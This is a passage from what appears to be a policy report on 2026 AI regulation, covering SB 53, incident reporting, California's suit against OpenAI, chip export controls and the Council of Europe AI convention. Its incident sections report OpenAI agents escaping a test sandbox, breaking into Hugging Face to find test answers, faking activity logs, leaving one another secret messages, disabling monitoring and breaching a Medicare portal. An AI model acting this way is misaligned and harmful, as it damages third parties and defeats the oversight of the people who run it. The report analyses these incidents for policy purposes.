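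There is one sign that a framework has restrained development itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model after the model reached the "Critical" threshold in the company's own framework. A pause is expensive, and SB 53 now requires OpenAI to follow that framework. But the pause came within weeks of the company's most embarrassing security failure, which would have been enough reason to pause on its own.

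The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this rating required safeguards under OpenAI's framework against the model acting contrary to instructions, and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work independently for long periods. If a regulator takes up the complaint, the outcome may depend on how that wording is interpreted.

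The more recent complaint is simpler, because anyone can check whether a document is on a website. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. But only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and neither complaint has led to a public case under that law.

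### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models were supposed to have no internet access except through one internal service that fetched software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials among other means, because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

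About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

This looks like exactly the kind of event a safety regulator would want to hear about. But at a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law counts only four things as critical safety incidents:

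- someone gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so any duty to report it would rest on deception. KQED explains that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. According to METR's investigation, as described by Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. One can reasonably argue that OpenAI owed the state a report,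 though this depends on whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state disagreed, and no court has considered the question.

A later incident fits the definition better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were in ordinary internal use, so the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. Even the versions legislators see may leave out what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The first anonymised summaries are due in 2027.

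Europe's definition is broader, including serious harm to property and infringements of fundamental rights. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, so OpenAI could not easily argue that the Act covered none of them. Yet according to Gao, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. If OpenAI did owe the AI Office a report in July, that was a few weeks before the office could fine anyone for failing to send one. Any report owed on the hijacking of a German website in May, which Mission Local, citing Reuters, attributes to OpenAI's agents, would also have been due before the office could issue fines.

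### Who had to tell Australia

At about 4 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages that the government later gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

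OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff read it almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

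No AI law appears to have required OpenAI to tell Australia anything about the breach. California's SB 53 requires reports to the state, but public accounts of the breach mention no injury or deception of OpenAI that would have triggered one. A report under the EU Act would have gone to Brussels, if the Act covered an internal agent at all. New York's law, which requires reports to New York, was not yet in force. Under each law, the developer reports to the government that regulates it, and that government has no general duty to pass the report on to the victim.

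Australia's own data breach laws did not require the attacker to report the breach. They place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, and only when people are likely to suffer serious harm. That makes sense when the attacker is a criminal who will never confess. Here the attacker was a company with detailed logs, and for almost three months Services Australia did not know there was anything to report.

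The deadlines in the newer laws would have made a difference if they had applied. OpenAI had certainly recorded the breach by 12 August. Counting from that date, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August. Only better monitoring would have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach, because these deadlines start on discovery.

OpenAI faced other consequences for the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised its response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and set out new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Information Age reports that the breach has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

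### California's lawsuit

The most serious legal action so far rests primarily on general state law rather than an AI statute. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and issued a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its cover the state's general unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53.

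In the unfair competition claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but failed to follow its internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. If a court agrees, a company's voluntary statements about safety will have become enforceable under an ordinary law on deceptive business practices. The nuisance claim is that the testing itself was a danger to everyone with a computer on the internet. That argument is more novel and probably harder to win.

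OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the inquiry by refusing to give details of all the incidents and sending redacted documents.

The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, that would come to $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can also count each misleading statement or each person misled as a violation, which could produce a much larger sum. More importantly, Bonta has asked the court to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

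OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. His complaint has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins too, and a company that discloses more gives prosecutors more information to use against it. But Bonta's case is partly about incidents that OpenAI did not disclose. The case is at an early stage, and the allegations remain unproven.

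Besides this suit and the private class action, OpenAI may face federal action. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

### Whether the laws ask for too little

Critics of SB 53 say that companies can meet its duties on paper. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that no frontier company had met the thresholds for reporting an incident when the law passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

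State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had first proposed a tougher bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that by regulating only the largest models, it could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

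Wiener's claim is hard to verify, but the investigation of the attack shows why mandatory audits would have helped. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Under a mandatory audit, the law, rather than the company, could set the scope.

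The main defence of SB 53 is that it was meant to be limited. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets the state base its rules on demonstrated risks. *Trust but Verify* also treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and accepts that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a reasonable defence of disclosure, but not of the current definition of an incident, because a law meant to gather evidence should have captured the best evidence of 2026.

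The laws also let companies set their own thresholds, as the Seoul pledge did. Once a promise is enforceable, a cautious lawyer will want it to be vague, and a weak framework may be easier to comply with than a strong one. Regulators can counter this only if they can reject a framework as inadequate. The AI Office can press a company on whether its measures satisfy Article 55, while California's attorney general is mostly limited to holding a company to what it wrote.

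California is already moving beyond disclosure. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked in August for a tougher version, though it still preferred a national law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom told state agencies to draft new rules, including the kind of "kill switch" he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He has also signed SB 813, which *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks* (Manteca Bulletin) describes as the first state framework for independent assessments of AI. In November, he announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The incidents seem to have prompted these changes within four months, after two years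 of argument had failed to do so.

### Attempts to override the states

A federal law could override much of state AI law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta says he was among those who lobbied against the ban, which was rejected that July. He argued that a fast-changing technology needs the flexibility that states can offer. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

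Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so removing the state laws now would leave American developers with only the White House accord and any obligations under EU law. But there is a serious case for a single national law. Developers sell the same model in every state, and three reporting deadlines for one incident mean extra work for a security team that should be dealing with the incident. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by allowing California to accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal rule in place of its own. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, still told Mission Local after the attack that regulation belongs at the federal level.

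Companies could also challenge the laws themselves. In its case against AB 2013, xAI argues that compulsory disclosure takes trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and forces it to speak in violation of the First. Sokhansanj thinks developers could raise the same arguments against other transparency laws. The trade secrets argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact them, but the forced speech argument could apply to any duty to publish a framework. The speech argument would be harder to use against a duty to report incidents to the government in confidence.

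## Export controls on chips and AI models

Under an export control, a company must get permission before it ships a product, and shipping without permission is an offence. By contrast, a developer that breaks California's law can release its model before it has to answer to the attorney general. Governments have long applied export controls to weapons and sensitive machinery. Since 2022 the United States has also used them to limit how much computing power Chinese AI developers can get. Chip makers, equipment makers and now cloud companies therefore have to know who their customers are and who owns those customers.

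### From an agreed list to a compliance office

The main international agreement on exports of this kind is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, Russia and most EU countries, but not China. The members agree by consensus on a list of weapons and a list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each entry describes a product by its technical characteristics, such as a computer's speed. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each member decides for itself whether to approve a particular sale.

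Each government then writes the list into national law. The EU does this in an annex to its dual-use regulation, and the United States in its Commerce Control List. A company that wants to export a listed item applies for a licence, and officials grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. The company's compliance office works out which products need a licence and blocks shipments that lack one. Wassenaar members agreed guidelines for such offices in 2011, but the list and the guidelines bind a company only if national law makes them binding.

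The process can be slow. In December 2013 the members agreed to control certain software for breaking into computers. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, companies and security researchers objected that it would obstruct ordinary defensive work, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate the wording. The department did not issue its rule until October 2021. Agreement has become harder since Russia, which can block any addition to the lists, invaded Ukraine in 2022.

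### A policy that began in one country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export licensing agency, announced the American controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, before any other government had agreed to do the same. The controls, which did not come from the Wassenaar lists, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them, with the stated aim of limiting China's ability to modernise its armed forces in ways that threaten the United States and its allies.

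The United States could do this alone largely because its export law also covers some products outside the country. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Under "foreign direct product" rules, a product made abroad can need an American licence if it results from American technology or comes from a factory that depends on it. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended these rules to more foreign-made products.

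Chipmaking equipment was harder for the United States to control alone, because ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could have sold Chinese factories the equipment that American suppliers no longer could. In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments, though none of the three published a text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Neither country's rules name China, and neither government adopted the American limits on AI chips.

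National law therefore came first, and a partial agreement between states followed. American law alone is enough to explain why Nvidia stopped selling its best chips to China. The 2023 understanding plausibly led to the Dutch rule, which followed within months and restricted machines that ASML wanted to sell. But it does not explain why China lacks ASML's most advanced machines. Those were already on the Wassenaar list, and the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell one there.

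Negotiations with China have tended to loosen the controls. Many of the controls depend on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties to whom controlled exports need a licence. BIS can add a company if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Weeks later Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce, and BIS suspended the change for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

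### What an exporter has to do

Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, has its headquarters in California and wants to send 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a data centre it runs in Malaysia. It plans to rent them to a games company in Singapore whose parent company is in Beijing.

Halden's compliance office starts by classifying the chips. BIS rates AI chips mainly by "total processing performance", the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, well inside the controlled range.

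The office then screens the customer, its owners and the intended use. The games company may not be on the Entity List, but its Chinese parent still matters because, since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Exporters asked this year whether the requirement still applied, and BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did.

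Halden is keeping the chips and renting them out, so a newer rule applies, in effect since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence if the exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies with a Chinese parent. A thousand H200s provide 15.8 million units, so Halden would need a licence unless an exception applied. Renting out only 700 would keep it under the limit, at 11.1 million, but it would also have to count any chips it rented to such companies from linked data centres. Halden could not avoid the requirement by declining to ask who owns a customer, because American export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge.

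Finally, Halden has to keep its records for five years, so that it can show what it knew about the games company when it shipped the chips. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, suggests that cloud companies and data centres also log who uses the chips, when and from where, and write contracts that let them audit or cut off a customer. It advises them to check that a buyer has enough power, cooling and space to run what it orders.

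### Chip makers and the H200

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200, and chips no more powerful, to China. BIS had refused such sales by default, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it considers each application individually. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay US customers' orders, and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of shipments to US customers. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

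An outside laboratory must also test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. These rules define independence much more clearly than the White House accord does for AI auditors, though measuring a chip's speed is much easier than judging whether a model is safe. The test can't show what happens to the chips after export.

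US permission to sell H200 chips to China led to few sales at first. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible in July even though more Chinese buyers had US licences. By then the obstacle was partly China's own requirement for permission to import the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first H200s. The US is thought to have allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

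Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data centre revenue from China, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

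American policy may have contributed to the halt, because BIS had issued new rules the day before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia also announced a board committee on export controls and national security that day. But Beijing's refusal to admit the chips is probably the larger cause. Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large imports. That figure is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion in sales, since the chips would be worth $12 billion even at $20,000 each. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold. Either way, the halt is poor evidence of the effect of American controls, because Nvidia had permission to make these sales.

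Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but AI chips and export controls were still in dispute, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Cloud companies and remote access

Until this November, a Chinese company could legally rent many chips abroad that it could not buy. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A developer in Shanghai could therefore train a model on controlled chips in Malaysia without anyone shipping a chip to China. Some chip licences carried conditions on remote use, but there was no general ban.

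In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The rule of 19 November instead controls chips according to what the data centre will do with them. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

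Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains the other main changes. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence because of the risk of diversion, though companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exclusion. Halden could use the exclusion for its own data centre in Malaysia, but would still need a licence for its Chinese-owned customer. Data centres that already provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

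The new rule may also lead to disputes about past arrangements. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. BIS has suggested that some earlier arrangements of this kind were already illegal, but Morrison Foerster considers this contestable. Morrison Foerster's view seems fair, given what BIS told the industry in 2009 and 2014.

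It is too early to say what the rule has changed. By February outsiders may be able to see whether data centres have dropped Chinese customers or moved them onto chips the controls don't cover, but BIS does not normally publish licence applications.

### Developers and model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that would have controlled AI models directly. It created a new category for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights. The category covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold California later adopted. Halden could have given a copy of such a model to a French bank without a licence, because France was among the close allies exempted, but would have needed a licence to give one to a Brazilian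 bank.

The rationale for controlling model weights was that they are easier to move than chips. A company that obtains the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. But the rule also limited chip exports to most of the world, and industry and allied governments objected most strongly to those limits.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the category for weights this November, so no developer needed a licence under that category. The rule may have prompted some companies to improve their security in advance, but no company is known to have said so.

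A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers generally does not export anything, because the customer never receives the weights. A developer that sends unpublished weights abroad still has to consider general export law, including the Entity List. The government can also apply export controls to particular models, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 with the two Anthropic models that the company then took offline. The department was not enforcing any general control on weights at the time. With a published threshold, Anthropic would at least have known in advance which of its models needed a licence.

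### Applied Materials and the Korean route

The best-documented penalty in this field concerns ion implanters, chip-making machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon. Applied Materials, a Californian company, makes them, and one of its largest Chinese customers was SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker. The implanters were lightly controlled, and the company had generally sold such equipment to SMIC without needing a licence.

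On 25 September 2020, BIS informed Applied Materials by letter that it now needed a licence to sell this equipment to SMIC, because SMIC might divert it to military use. In December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the requirement to everything covered by American export law. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes what the company did next, based largely on the company's emails.

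Applied Materials applied for licences to keep shipping from its factory in Massachusetts. Since the spring, it had also been planning to ship through South Korea in case the rules tightened. The factory would partly build each machine and send it with the remaining parts to a subsidiary there, which would finish and test it, then ship it to SMIC. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. The implanters sold to SMIC brought in $112 million to $150 million a year, and managers feared that foreign competitors would take the business while BIS considered the applications.

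The company's trade compliance staff believed that the Korean machines did not need a licence. They relied on "substantial transformation", the customs-law idea that a product's country of origin can change if enough work is done on it in another country. They drew up a checklist that focused heavily on hours of labour. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block for any machine that passed the checklist.

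BIS rejected the theory because the test does not appear in export law. Production had started in Massachusetts and nearly all the parts came from there, so the finished machines were still American. A separate rule generally exempts foreign-made products if no more than 25% of their value is controlled American content, but BIS concluded that it did not apply because the machines were not foreign-made.

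BIS counted 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022, made up of 54 completed shipments and two attempted ones, worth $126,250,150 in total. The penalty of $252,500,300 is twice that amount. BIS (2026) described it as the legal maximum and the second-largest penalty it had ever imposed. According to Supply Chain Dive, the largest was the $300 million that the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay.

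Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) refers to evidence of active evasion, while Applied Materials (2026) attributes the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations. BIS's order accepts that the company's beliefs were mistaken, and the Justice Department closed its investigation without action. Still, the company set up the Korean process only for SMIC and kept supplying every other customer from Massachusetts. It probably believed its interpretation of the regulations, but it had a strong commercial reason to look for one that allowed the shipments.

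Applied Materials' $252.5 million fine was only about 1% of its revenue in 2022. If half the price of the machines was profit, the company made about $63 million on them. The fine would then be enough to deter a company that cared only about money if it thought it had at least a 25% chance of being caught. The fine also came almost five years after the first completed shipment.

The suspended export ban is a more serious threat. For three years, BIS can bar Applied Materials from exporting anything covered by American export law if the company fails to pay or to deliver two audits on time. Applied Materials earned about 90% of its revenue abroad in the period under investigation, so a ban could cripple it. The audits cover its exports of chip-making equipment to China in 2026 and 2027, and each report is due the following July. The company will conduct the audits itself, but it must send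 the results and supporting documents to BIS.

This case plainly counts as enforcement, one of the four grades of evidence. Applied Materials admitted the conduct, and BIS reports that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work there. But the company already had a compliance programme, screening software and experience with more than 1,100 licence applications, so outsiders looking at those before 2026 would probably have concluded that it was complying.

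In January 2026 BIS reached a $1.5 million settlement with Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories. Morrison Foerster, which does not name Exyte, explains that the company's Chinese subsidiary had transferred manufacturing items to a plant on the Entity List. American export law still applied to the items, even though they were already in China and the seller was European. The penalty was about 0.6% of the one Applied Materials paid. Part of the difference presumably reflects the value of the goods, since the legal maximum rises with it.

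### Chips redesigned to fit the limits

Each time BIS set a limit, Nvidia designed a chip for China that fell just below it. This is unusually clear evidence that a rule changed a company's conduct.

| Chip for China | Limit at the time | The chip's figure | What BIS did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | 600 gigabytes per second between chips | 400 | Restricted it in October 2023 |
| H800 (2023) | 600 gigabytes per second between chips | 400 | Restricted it in October 2023 |
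| H20 (2024) | 2,400 in total processing performance | About 2,370 | Required a licence in April 2025 |

The A800 appeared within weeks of the first controls. It was essentially an existing chip, the A100, with slower connections to other chips. Those connections matter when thousands of chips train a model together, so no customer would have asked for slower ones. The H20 scored only about 1% below its limit, which is hard to explain unless it was designed around that limit.

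These chips complied with the law but weakened its effect. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the basis for the R1 model that brought it worldwide attention. The H20 was slow at calculation but could move data in and out of memory faster than the restricted H100, which made it useful for running models. BIS did not limit memory speed in 2023, but its January 2026 rule does.

Nvidia also lost sales. When BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell and purchases it had committed to. It reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of chips that quarter. The new licence requirement clearly caused these losses, which appear in Nvidia's audited accounts.

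Dutch controls had a less visible effect on ASML's total sales. China accounted for about 14% of the company's revenue in 2022 and more than a third in 2024, as Chinese factories bought older machines that ASML could still sell under the rules.

### Anthropic's limits on Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it doesn't serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company can't use Claude. No general American law required this, and the later remote-access rule covers renting chips, not using a finished model.

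Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use its models to develop competing ones. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, but Anthropic has not published figures that would confirm this.

BIS announced its own 50% ownership rule more than three weeks later, so it cannot have compelled Anthropic to act. The BIS rule is also narrower, since it covers only companies owned by parties on certain lists, and it has been suspended for most of its existence. Anthropic had long campaigned for stronger export controls and may have wanted to act consistently with that position. It also had a commercial interest in keeping competitors from learning from its models.

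The policy did not keep out every Chinese developer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. Anthropic presumably does refuse customers who declare a Chinese owner, but those are the easiest to identify.

### How many chips reached China illegally

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates vary widely. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They relied on press reports and other public evidence of individual deals, so they may have missed many transactions or counted some twice.

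The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction of April 2025. At $30,000 to $60,000 each, that would be roughly 17,000 to 33,000 chips. At that pace, about 67,000 to 133,000 chips would reach China in a full year, which is within Grunewald and Fist's range, although those three months may not have been typical.

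Criminal cases give firmer but much lower figures. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced an operation against a network that it said had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of AI chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips over roughly two years. Prosecutors find only some of the smuggling, so their cases set a minimum. The cases also undermine the May 2025 statement by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that there was no evidence of diversion.

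For comparison, analysts believe Nvidia legally sold around a million H20s to China in 2024. An H100 can do several times as many calculations per second as an H20, so 140,000 smuggled H100s would have added substantially to China's capacity for training models, but 10,000 would have made little difference.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This is good evidence that the controls hindered at least one leading developer, since a founder gains little by telling investors and staff that the company is short of equipment. Chinese companies have also paid smugglers' prices for chips and rented chips abroad, which suggests that they could not get enough at home.

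Opponents of the controls reply that Chinese developers did well anyway and learned to train models more efficiently because of the shortage. Huang has argued for years that the United States should not concede the Chinese market, because customers cut off from Nvidia will build up its competitors. He had an obvious commercial interest, but James reports that Chinese-made chips were taking over the domestic market by August 2026. The Chinese government had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy.

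Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Supporters of the controls can point out that no Chinese model took the lead in that period, while critics can reply that seven months is a small return on a policy that cost American companies billions. The comparison does not settle the question because neither side knows how large the gap would have been with free trade in chips, and no comparable country faced the same shortage without the controls.

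Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October 2023, and the chips they had already bought stayed useful for years, so models released in 2023 and 2024 provide little evidence about the effect of a strict ban. The controls have most likely reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, but how much they have held back the models is much less certain. China began refusing large shipments of the H200 this year, so researchers also have to separate the effect of the American limits from that of Beijing's own.

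## The Council of Europe AI convention and the proposed Manchester Compact

American chip controls applied to companies despite little agreement between states. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has more agreement, with 20 countries and the European Union as signatories, but it has not yet taken effect. It is a binding treaty, though each government can choose how far to apply its duties to private companies. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to secure a further agreement called the Manchester Compact.

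### What the convention covers

The Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, and countries outside Europe can join. Its main duties are in Chapters II to VI. Governments must protect equality and privacy, make someone accountable for harm, give people a way to complain, and ensure that risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed repeatedly. They must also consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium.

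Two exclusions matter for frontier models. The treaty excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The attack on Hugging Face began as a test, but OpenAI's agents reached customers' data, so a lawyer could argue that the treaty covers such a test. It probably would not cover a dangerous model that stayed inside the company and harmed nobody.

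### The choice over private companies

Under Article 3, a government must apply the convention to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

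The choice would make little difference to Halden's address model, because the convention covers use by public authorities, including the police, in every country that joins. But suppose Halden also sells private letting agencies in Norway and Ukraine a model that scores rental applicants. According to the declarations reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to private companies, while Ukraine will take other appropriate measures.

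Suppose both countries have ratified, and the model turns down a tenant in Oslo and another in Kyiv. Norway must have rules ensuring that someone has assessed and documented the risk to tenants' rights. The tenant in Oslo must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest the decision. If Norwegian law provided none of this, Norway would breach the treaty.

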